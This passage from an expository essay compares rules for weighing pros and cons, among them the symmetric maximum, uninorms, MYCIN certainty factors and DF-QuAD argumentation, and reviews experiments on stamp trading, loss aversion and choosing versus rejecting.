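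The breakfast counts only if it comes after the other two have cancelled.

No definition can make the operation associative if combining two pros gives the stronger one, opposites cancel to 0, and combining 0 with a pro leaves the pro unchanged. Let a and b be two pros, with b the stronger. Then (−b ∘ b) ∘ a = 0 ∘ a = a, but −b ∘ (b ∘ a) = −b ∘ b = 0. This proof does not depend on the result of combining a pro with a weaker con. Grabisch also proves that, under his conditions, no other operation is associative in more cases than the symmetric maximum. With the symmetric maximum, the grouping can matter only when the strongest pro and the strongest con are equally strong.

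Luc could keep associativity by giving up cancellation. Grabisch shows that an equal pro and con must then combine into something at least as strong as either of them. If improving an argument may never lower the score, the result must be exactly as strong as each of them. For example, a cautious person could use the con's value in every tie, which gives the hotel −0.8 in any order. Grabisch rejects this because he thinks equal gains and losses should give a neutral score, though people who react more strongly to cons might accept it.

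One can also record the strongest pro and the strongest con as a pair without ever merging them. This is associative, but it leaves some options unranked, as the Pareto rule does. Unlike Dubois and colleagues, Grabisch considers unranked options undesirable in decision making.

### Fixing the order in advance

Grabisch's solution is to keep the symmetric maximum and adopt a *computation rule*, a fixed procedure for deciding which values to cancel first. The rule must match some way of placing brackets, so Luc cannot delete a con just because he dislikes it. The table applies three such rules to the list 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, −2, −3, −3 and to Luc's two holidays, where a strong argument counts as 2 and a weak one as 1.

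| Rule | Procedure | List | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Combine all the pros, combine all the cons, then combine the two results | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Strong | Cancel the strongest opposites one pair at a time | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Weak | Cancel the strongest opposites together with all their duplicates | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Luc chooses option a under the splitting and weak rules and is indifferent under the strong rule. The strong rule begins like Lexi, by cancelling the landscape against one of option a's strong cons. But the strongest remaining value then determines the score, so the tennis court, pool and disco don't affect it.

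The weak rule has the serious fault that improving a score can lower the overall result. A hotel with scores of 3, −3 and 1 gets 1, but if the weak pro improves to 3, all three values cancel and the hotel drops to 0. The other two rules never lower the result when a score improves, but the splitting rule gives 0 to every option whose strongest pro and con are equally strong, regardless of its other scores.

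There are many possibilities besides these three. Couceiro and Grabisch (2011), in *On the poset of computation rules for nonassociative calculus*, build computation rules from five elementary steps, such as removing duplicates of the strongest pro. They prove that there are uncountably many rules, no two of which agree on every list. Luc therefore needs a further reason to prefer one order to another.

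### Letting arguments accumulate

If Luc has meaningful numbers, he can give up the principle that the strongest argument wins. Grabisch (2006), in *Aggregation on bipolar scales*, describes all the operations that are commutative, associative and never decreasing, have 0 as a neutral value and make opposites cancel. They all have the form

x ∘ y = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + φ(y))

where φ is an increasing function that stretches the scale from −1 to 1 onto the whole number line and satisfies φ(−x) = −φ(x). In other words, one stretches the scale, adds in the ordinary way and squeezes the result back. One choice of φ, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, gives a simple formula:

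x ∘ y = (x + y)/(1 + xy)

Two pros of 0.6 combine to 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88, and a pro of 0.6 cancels a con of −0.6. The hotel now gets the same score in either order. The noise and the breakfast combine to −0.3/0.6 = −0.5, and adding the view gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the view and the noise are combined first, they cancel, and adding the breakfast also gives 0.5.

Mathematicians call such operations *uninorms* when they convert the scale to run from 0 to 1. A uninorm is commutative, associative and never decreasing, and its neutral value lies between the two ends of the scale. On that scale, a pro of 0.6 becomes 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and the formula amounts to multiplying odds. Two such pros give odds of 16 to 1, which is 0.88 on the original scale.

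Under these operations, enough weak arguments can outweigh any strong one unless it is at the end of the scale. For example, three pros of 0.3 combine to 0.73, which outweighs a con of −0.7. The operations are therefore unsuitable for someone who thinks that no number of swimming pools could make up for an undemocratic government.

The formula gives 0/0 when a pro of 1 meets a con of −1. Setting the result to 0 would make it depend on grouping again: (1 ∘ −1) ∘ 0.5 would be 0.5, but 1 ∘ (−1 ∘ 0.5) would be 0. In *Aggregation on bipolar scales*, Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues therefore require equal pros and cons to cancel only when they lie strictly between the ends of the scale, and set 1 ∘ −1 to either 1 or −1 by convention. This keeps the operation associative, but it means deciding in advance whether a pro of 1 outweighs a con of −1 or the reverse.

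Values near the ends of the scale also cause trouble. A pro of 0.999 and a con of −0.99 combine to about 0.82, a strongly positive score, although few people could tell those two strengths apart. If the strengths are swapped, the score is about −0.82.

The programmers of MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system, faced the same problem when combining evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their rule, given in the University of Texas at Austin's *Certainty Factor Combination*, combines two positive values into x + y(1 − x), so two values of 0.6 give 0.84. Negative values combine the same way with the signs reversed, and values with different signs give (x + y)/(1 − min(|x|, |y|)). The rule is associative, and *Van Melle's combining function in MYCIN is a representable uninorm* (De Baets and Fodor, 1999) gives a short proof that it belongs to the same family. It also fails for 1 and −1, where the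 formula gives 0/0.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* reinterprets MYCIN's values as transformed likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong. Multiplying these ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the diagnosis is right. If two reviewers copied the same complaint from a third, Luc would count it twice, even with an associative rule.

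Order can also matter when arguments have weights. Suppose Luc gives half weight to everything one friend tells him. If the friend reports two pros of 0.6 each, Luc could combine them and halve the result, which gives 0.44, or halve each pro and then combine them, which gives 0.55. *The Quest for Rings on Bipolar Scales* (Grabisch, De Baets and Fodor, 2008) proves that no multiplication of the kind it considers would always make the two results equal.

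### Totalling each side first

The other solution is to combine all the pros, combine all the cons, and then merge the two totals. Pros and cons are merged only once, so the merging operation does not need to be associative. The splitting rule and cumulative prospect theory both work this way. Luc can still consider arguments one at a time, but he has to remember both totals, because he cannot add the next argument correctly if he keeps only their difference.

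*Möbius representation of the bipolar decomposition integrals and its applications* (Abbas, Mesiar and Halaš, 2025) uses the splitting rule in a wider family of formulas. To calculate a *bipolar decomposition integral*, an analyst divides an option's scores into pieces, values each piece with a bi-capacity and adds up the values. The analyst repeats this for every permitted division, then combines the highest positive total with the lowest negative total by the symmetric maximum. Different restrictions on the pieces give different integrals, including the Choquet integral for bi-capacities.

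In one example, a doctor scores a treatment −0.5 for side effects, 0.7 for effectiveness and 0.4 for cost. If the pieces must be layers, the division is 0.4 of all three criteria, 0.1 of side effects and effectiveness, and 0.2 of effectiveness alone. These combinations have values of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, so the treatment's overall score is 0.15. If no two pieces may share a criterion, the best division puts effectiveness and cost in one piece and side effects in another, and the overall score is 0.14. A second treatment scores 0.19 with layers and 0.18 with separate pieces, so it ranks higher under both methods.

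The printed definition needs a correction because it sets no upper limit on how much of a con a piece may contain, so an analyst could make some totals as negative as she liked. In the worked results, each con evidently counts at its actual score. Even with this correction, the splitting rule can discard a lot of information. If the best division gave 0.3 and the worst −0.3, the option would get 0, whatever the divisions in between gave.

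### Supporters and attackers of a claim

Researchers in quantitative argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, also total each side first. In their networks, arguments support or attack a claim or one another, and each has a starting score from 0 to 1. Akhtar and Freeman (2026) explain in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* that "bipolar" refers to the networks' two relations, support and attack. The scores themselves are never negative, and the definition doesn't make 0.5 the boundary between good and bad.

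Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, proposed a widely used rule called DF-QuAD. It combines the supporters' strengths s₁, s₂, … into a total support S, and the attackers' strengths into a total attack T in the same way:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

If the claim has a starting score w, its final score is

- w + (1 − w)(S − T) if S is at least as large as T
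- w − w(T − S) if T is larger

Suppose the claim "Luc should take this holiday" starts with a score of 0.5 and has two supporters, scored 0.6 and 0.5, and one attacker, scored 0.7. The supporters' combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the attacker's is 0.7, so the claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

Totalling the arguments first makes a large difference here. If Luc applied the same formula to one argument at a time, the final score would favour whichever side came last. With the two supporters first, the score would rise to 0.8 and then 0.9 before the attacker cut it to 0.27. With the attacker first, it would fall to 0.15 and then rise to 0.66 and 0.83.

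The order still matters in one respect, because arguments can attack other arguments. If another argument with a value of 0.5 attacks the attacker, Luc has to apply that attack first. It lowers the attacker from 0.7 to 0.35, and the claim then gets 0.725. The network determines this order as long as no chain of arguments leads back to its starting point.

DF-QuAD can handle a supporter and an attacker that are both certain. Each side's total is 1, so the claim keeps its starting score. But once a side has an argument that is certain, its other arguments make no difference, which is another form of the drowning effect.

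The results depend on the starting scores, which someone has to supply. In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) calculate them from a ranking in which a person can mark each argument as "preferred" or "much more preferred" to the next. In their example, a robot must decide whether to feed a patient slowly or quickly. The patient cares much more about safety than about relaxation, and a little more about relaxation than about enjoyment. If a "much more" step is three times as large as an ordinary one and the scores run from 0.8 to 0.2, the arguments about safety, relaxation and enjoyment get 0.8, 0.35 and 0.2.

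This saves the patient from having to invent numbers, but the designer still chooses the two ends of the range, and that choice can change the decision. If each of Luc's holidays starts at 0.5, two equally reasonable ranges lead DF-QuAD to opposite results:

| Strong and weak arguments | Option a | Option b | Luc's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.34 | a |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.59 | b |

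Under the operations that accumulate arguments, such as (x + y)/(1 + xy), Luc would choose b with either range, because the landscape cancels the airline, as under Lexi. DF-QuAD combines the price and the airline first, and with the first range the second con raises the attack only from 0.8 to 0.96.

Civit and colleagues compared DF-QuAD with two other rules for networks, both of which add up the supporters and subtract the attackers before adjusting the starting score. They generated 30,000 random combinations of preferences and design choices for the feeding robot. The two other rules led to the same decision as each other in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, but DF-QuAD matched them in only 81 to 85 per cent. Civit and colleagues attribute the difference to DF-QuAD's strong reaction to arguments with scores near 1. They tested only one network of six arguments, so the figures could be quite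 different for other networks.

One way to measure how much an argument contributed to a claim's final score is to remove it and see how far the score falls. In the example that gave 0.55, removing the 0.6 supporter lowers the score by 0.15 and removing the 0.5 supporter lowers it by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.40. Each supporter partly makes up for the loss of the other, so adding the separate drops underestimates what the two contribute together.

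Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2026), in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, therefore measure the contribution of whole groups of arguments, such as all those one person put forward. Under one of the other rules, they found a network in which two arguments each lower a claim's score separately but raise it together. They also adapt the Shapley value, which averages contributions over all orders, to groups. For the single arguments in the example, the Shapley values are 0.225 and 0.175 for the supporters and −0.35 for the attacker. These sum to 0.05, the claim's rise from 0.5 to 0.55.

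## Do people weigh pros and cons as these rules predict?

To test whether people choose as these rules predict, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 62 adults, with an average age of 24, to trade stamps from the fictional country of Poldevia. They chose these stamps because nobody could know what they were worth. Participants learned only that four stamps were rare and treasured by collectors, and that four others were common and added much less to a collection. Receiving a rare stamp was therefore a strong pro and giving one away was a strong con, while receiving or giving away a common stamp was a weak pro or con.

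Each participant made 33 choices. Bonnefon and Fargier explain that most of these were between two clubs to join. Each club offered some stamps as a welcome gift and charged others as a membership fee. In the first five choices, participants chose between joining a club and keeping things as they were. They could pick either option, say they were indifferent, or say they were unable to decide.

The experiment tested the seven rules that disagree about Luc's holidays, plus a combined rule that crosses out shared arguments and then applies the implicative rule. The table shows how often each rule predicted a participant's answer. The last two columns leave out situations where the rule predicts a tie or an inability to decide. The figures for tallying are averages of the published choices, and the other percentages come from Bonnefon and Fargier.

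| Rule | Correct in all 33 situations (%) | Situations where it favours one option | Correct in those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexi | 77 | 32 | 79 |
| BiLexi | 64 | 24 | 82 |
| Tallying | 51 | 32 | 52 |
| Crossing out, then implicative | 39 | 18 | 70 |
| Discri | 32 | 12 | 83 |
| Pareto | 31 | 18 | 53 |
| Implicative | 23 | 12 | 57 |
| BiPoss | 13 | 4 | 83 |

Lexi was also the best predictor for each of the 62 participants, and BiLexi always came second. The average therefore doesn't hide a group of people who used another rule on the list.

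BiPoss did badly because it predicts a tie in all but four situations, and people rarely said they were indifferent. In those four, most people chose the option it favours. Everybody preferred a rare stamp plus a common one to the same rare stamp alone, although BiPoss, Pareto and the implicative rule all ignore the common stamp. Discri predicts this choice because it cancels the rare stamp, which appears in both options. But everybody also took the extra common stamp when the two rare stamps were different, and Discri doesn't predict that because there is no shared stamp to cancel.

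Tallying failed for the opposite reason. In one choice, people could either give away one rare stamp or give away two rare stamps in return for four common ones. The second option is better by a simple count, but 86 per cent chose the first.

### Where people could not decide

Lexi and BiLexi make the same prediction in 24 of the 33 situations, so Lexi's lead comes entirely from the other nine. In these, BiLexi predicts that people will be unable to decide, whereas under Lexi the strong arguments cancel out. On average, 61 per cent of people answered as Lexi predicts and 18 per cent as BiLexi predicts, but the nine situations are very different from one another.

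| Situation | First option | Second option | First (%) | Second (%) | Indifferent (%) | Unable to decide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Swap one rare stamp for another | No trade | 3 | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| 4 | Swap one rare stamp for another and get a common one | No trade | 73 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| 11 | Give away a common stamp | Swap one rare stamp for another | 45 | 38 | 3 | 14 |
| 12 | Get one rare stamp, give away four common ones | Get two rare stamps, give away one | 14 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
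| 14 | Get one rare stamp, give away two | Get four common stamps, give away one rare | 10 | 45 | 3 | 42 |
| 15 | As in 14, but with no stamp in both fees | As in 14, but with no stamp in both fees | 7 | 45 | 3 | 45 |

Situation 12 clearly supports Lexi. Each option brings a net gain of one rare stamp, so the choice should depend on the four common stamps, and 86 per cent chose as Lexi predicts. Situation 4 also supports cancellation. Hardly anyone wanted to swap one rare stamp for another, but most people did so when the swap came with a common stamp. If the rare stamp gained and the rare stamp lost had been incomparable, such a small bonus should not have been enough to decide the choice.

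Situation 15 is Luc's choice in stamps, except that the second option has four weak pros where his option b has three. Lexi predicts that people will choose the second option and BiLexi predicts that they will be unable to decide. Each prediction matched the answers of about 45 per cent of participants. Almost nobody chose the first option, which the Pareto and implicative rules predict. Because situation 15 was a draw, and more people in situation 11 chose the option Lexi ranks lower, Bonnefon and Fargier are not quite right that Lexi predicts the most common answer in all nine situations.

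BiLexi treats situations 12 and 15 alike, but nobody said they were unable to decide in situation 12, while nearly half did in situation 15. The obvious difference is that both options leave a person better off in situation 12 and worse off in situation 15. The same pattern holds across the experiment. Lexi rates both options as better than no trade in eleven situations, and nobody said they were unable to decide in any of them. In the eleven where it rates both as worse than no trade, an average of 15 per cent said so.

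None of the eight rules predicts this, because a rule that only compares two options does not treat a choice between two bad ones differently. Some participants may have said they could not decide when they meant they would rather join neither club. If so, the neutral level affected their answers even though it was not an option.

### How much the stamps can show

The published percentages for single situations may cover only about half of the 62 participants, although neither article mentions this. Many cells in the table contain 7 per cent, but no whole number of people out of 62 rounds to that, since four people round to 6 per cent and five to 8. Every row does fit a group of 29 people, to within a percentage point. Bonnefon and Fargier also write that between 66 and 95 per cent of participants avoided the drowning effect in the twelve situations designed to produce it, whereas the table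 shows 72 to 100 per cent choosing the better option in those situations. The possible gap in the table hardly affects the main result, because averaging Lexi's successes over the table gives 78 per cent, close to the reported 77.

More seriously, the experiment cannot distinguish Lexi from ordinary addition. Someone who adds up the stamps, counting each rare one as 5 and each common one as 1, gives the same answer as Lexi in all 33 situations, because no option involves more than four common stamps. Bonnefon and Fargier conclude that 80 to 90 per cent of people ranked the arguments in a purely qualitative way, since only 10 to 20 per cent preferred four common stamps to one rare one. But the 80 to 90 per cent may have thought that a rare stamp was worth five or ten common ones. To test whether strong arguments outweigh any number of weak ones, an experimenter would have to offer forty common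 stamps for one rare one.

Bonnefon and colleagues also picked the situations to make the rules disagree. On average, two rules gave the same prediction only 41 per cent of the time. This helps in comparing rules, but it means that 77 per cent is not an estimate of how often Lexi would predict everyday decisions. The stamps had only two levels of strength, and the instructions told people which stamps belonged to each. Luc, by contrast, has to judge the strength of each argument himself, and he may change his mind while making the list.

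The two articles about the stamps describe one experiment, with the same 62 people and table of choices. No other research group appears to have repeated it, so the evidence that people use Lexi comes from a single sample and an invented hobby.

### Do cons weigh more than pros?

Lexi's two least successful predictions involved swapping one rare stamp for another. Lexi treats the swap as equal to no trade, but in situation 3, 3 per cent wanted to swap and 34 per cent preferred to keep what they had. In situation 11, 45 per cent gave away a common stamp to avoid the swap. Bonnefon and Fargier call people who answer this way "qualitative pessimists" and estimate that they made up 28 to 34 per cent of the sample.

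One explanation is the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value a thing more highly if one already owns it. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that this explanation would apply only to trades. Terrible reviews of a favourite director's film don't take away anything Emma owns, so on this explanation she should still be indifferent between that film, with its one strong pro and one strong con, and an evening at home. If cons weigh more in general, as the negativity bias implies, she should stay at home. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because every con in it was the loss of a stamp.

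It does suggest that the extra weight was small. Suppose people added up the values of the stamps. The 90 per cent who preferred one rare stamp to four common ones valued a common stamp at less than a quarter of a rare one. For the 73 per cent who accepted the swap in situation 4, the common stamp made up for any extra weight they gave to the rare stamp they lost. At least 63 per cent gave both answers, and for them losing a rare stamp weighed less than 1.25 times as much as gaining one.

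For weak arguments, some answers suggest the opposite. At least 18 per cent of people accepted the swap when it came with a common stamp, but gave away a common stamp to avoid the swap when it came with nothing. If they were adding up values, gaining a common stamp mattered more to them than losing one. This would fit the positivity offset, though careless answers could also produce the pattern. Bonnefon and colleagues think their experiment doesn't test this, because no situation set weak pros against weak cons. They add that data from an experiment that Bonnefon published with Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade in 2005 appear to fit both tendencies.

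Researchers have far more evidence about gambles, where they measure loss aversion with a number, λ. A person with a λ of 2 gives a loss twice the weight of an equal gain. If we ignore other attitudes to risk, she will accept an even chance of losing €100 only if she could win at least €200. The best-known estimate is 2.25, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 article. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that this was the median for 25 graduate students who made hypothetical choices, yet economists still use it in models of financial markets.

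Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates from 150 papers. The median was 1.69, and about 94 per cent were above 1, meaning that losses weighed more than gains. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), reports an average of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Two earlier reviews gave lower figures. A review of consumers' choices between brands found 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies. The other review fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles on gambles and found 1.31. Loss aversion appears in all three reviews, but its size depends on which studies the reviewers include and how they analyse them.

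Most of these experiments used students. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) instead surveyed 3,000 people in samples representative of the United States, with real money at stake. In one question, people chose between nothing and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. On average the gamble loses a dollar, so anyone who is loss averse should refuse it. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, 60 per cent accepted, compared with 28 per cent of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Chapman and colleagues had asked 87 experts to predict the results. The experts expected 31 per cent of the students to accept, which was nearly right, but only 30 per cent of the general public.

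A general fondness for gambling does not explain this, because only 39 per cent of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90 when no loss was possible. Chapman and colleagues then estimated λ for individuals, using a program that chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. Around half the population was *loss tolerant*, with a λ below 1. These people were more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in shares, so the measure is related to behaviour outside the survey.

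Sceptics argue that the method often creates the effect. Chapman and colleagues cite work by Eyal Ert, Ido Erev, Eldad Yechiam and others showing that estimates of loss aversion rise when the possible gains in an experiment are larger than the possible losses, or when refusing a gamble means leaving things as they are. In one large survey of the general population, people judged 56 gambles, none of which would lose money on average, so their answers could hardly have revealed much loss tolerance. David Gal and Derek Rucker make a broader objection in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), attributing much of the classic evidence to inertia. On their account, a person who keeps her own stamp may just see no reason to exchange it for an equally good one. That would explain situation 3, but not situation 11, where people had to give up a stamp either way.

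Other large studies support loss aversion. In *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), Kellen Mrkva, Eric Johnson and colleagues found it in five samples totalling 17,720 people. It was weaker among those with more education and more knowledge of what they were choosing, whereas Chapman and colleagues found more loss aversion among people with high cognitive ability. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the original prospect theory experiments in 19 countries and reproduced most of the 1979 results. Their replication has limited bearing on loss aversion because the 1979 problems offered gambles with only gains or only losses, and λ cancels out unless a gamble has both.

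We can therefore expect cons to weigh somewhat more than equal pros on average, but we can't assume that they do for a particular person. The figures also concern uncertain sums of money. Brown and colleagues left out studies of riskless choice, which compare what people would pay for a thing with the price at which they would sell it, because most were not designed to estimate λ. A holiday's landscape and its price are both certain, and nobody has shown that the same number applies to them, so an analyst has to ask Luc how much more his cons weigh.

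### Choosing one option or rejecting the other

Even if an analyst measured Luc's weights, they might change depending on how the question is asked. Eldar Shafir argued this in *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993). He asked people to imagine serving on the jury in a custody case. Parent A had average income, health and working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work, had an extremely active social life and suffered from minor health problems. Half the participants said which parent should get custody, and the other half said which should be denied it.

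With only two parents, denying custody to one means awarding it to the other. If people ranked the parents the same way for both questions, the percentage awarding custody to parent B and the percentage denying it would add up to about 100. Instead, 64 per cent awarded custody to parent B and 55 per cent denied it, a total of 119. Shafir got a similar result with two holiday resorts. One was average in every respect, and the other had gorgeous beaches, lots of sunshine and an ultra-modern hotel, but very cold water, strong winds and no nightlife. When people chose a resort, 67 per cent took the second, and when they had reservations at both and had to cancel one, 48 per cent cancelled the second.

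Shafir suggested that people look for reasons that fit the task. Pros are reasons to choose and cons are reasons to reject, so each kind gets more weight in its own task, and an option with many of both gets picked whether people are asked to choose or to reject. This would count against all the rules tested with the stamps, since each gives an argument the same strength however the question is worded. For example, Luc might book option a when asked which holiday he wants, but cancel it when asked which he could do without.

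The finding has not held up well. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), a project in which many laboratories repeated 28 psychology experiments, 7,901 people judged the custody case. About 46 per cent awarded custody to parent B and 48 per cent denied it. The total was about 93, below 100, so the effect was slightly opposite to the one Shafir found. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results like his, two gave the opposite and four showed no effect, and the overall effect was almost exactly zero. People may see a parent who travels for work differently than they did in 1993, but that probably doesn't explain the results across all eight problems.

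Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for an explanation Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. According to Wedell, differences between options, whether pros or cons, matter more when people choose than when they reject. So when people choose, an option that most of them like does especially well, and one that most of them dislike does especially badly. The wording of the question can still matter on this account, but it does not give pros and cons different weights.

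### Does writing the list help?

The experiments above gave people a finished list of pros and cons. Most of the evidence on whether making a list improves decisions comes from counselling. In the 1970s, the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann developed a *balance sheet*, on which a person writes down what she and others would gain or lose from each option. In an early trial, Michael Hoyt and Janis (1975) telephoned women who had just signed up for an exercise class. Those who filled in a balance sheet about the class attended more often over the following weeks than those who filled in one about an unrelated topic or none at all.

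These women had already decided to exercise. William Miller and Gary Rose reviewed the later research in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* (2015) and concluded that filling in a balance sheet of pros and cons tends to weaken commitment to change in people who are still undecided, though it may strengthen commitment in those who have made up their minds. A likely reason is that a smoker who fills in both columns spends half her time thinking of arguments for smoking. Miller and Rose advise counsellors who want to encourage a change to ask mainly about the reasons for it, and to keep the balance sheet for decisions they intend to stay neutral on, such as whether to have children or donate a kidney.

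Weaker commitment to a change is a failure only if the change is known to be good for the person. If Luc fills in his two columns and becomes less eager to travel, he may have discovered that neither holiday is worth the money. Trials that measure attendance or the intention to quit cannot show whether people made better decisions by their own standards.

Timothy Wilson and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). They asked some students to write down why they liked or disliked each poster in a set, then let all the students choose one to take home. Those who gave reasons tended to choose different posters from the others, and were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Wilson suggests that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to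 them. The experiment was small, and choosing a poster is mostly a matter of taste. A holiday has a price and an airline as well as a landscape, and Luc could easily forget one of them if he did not write it down.
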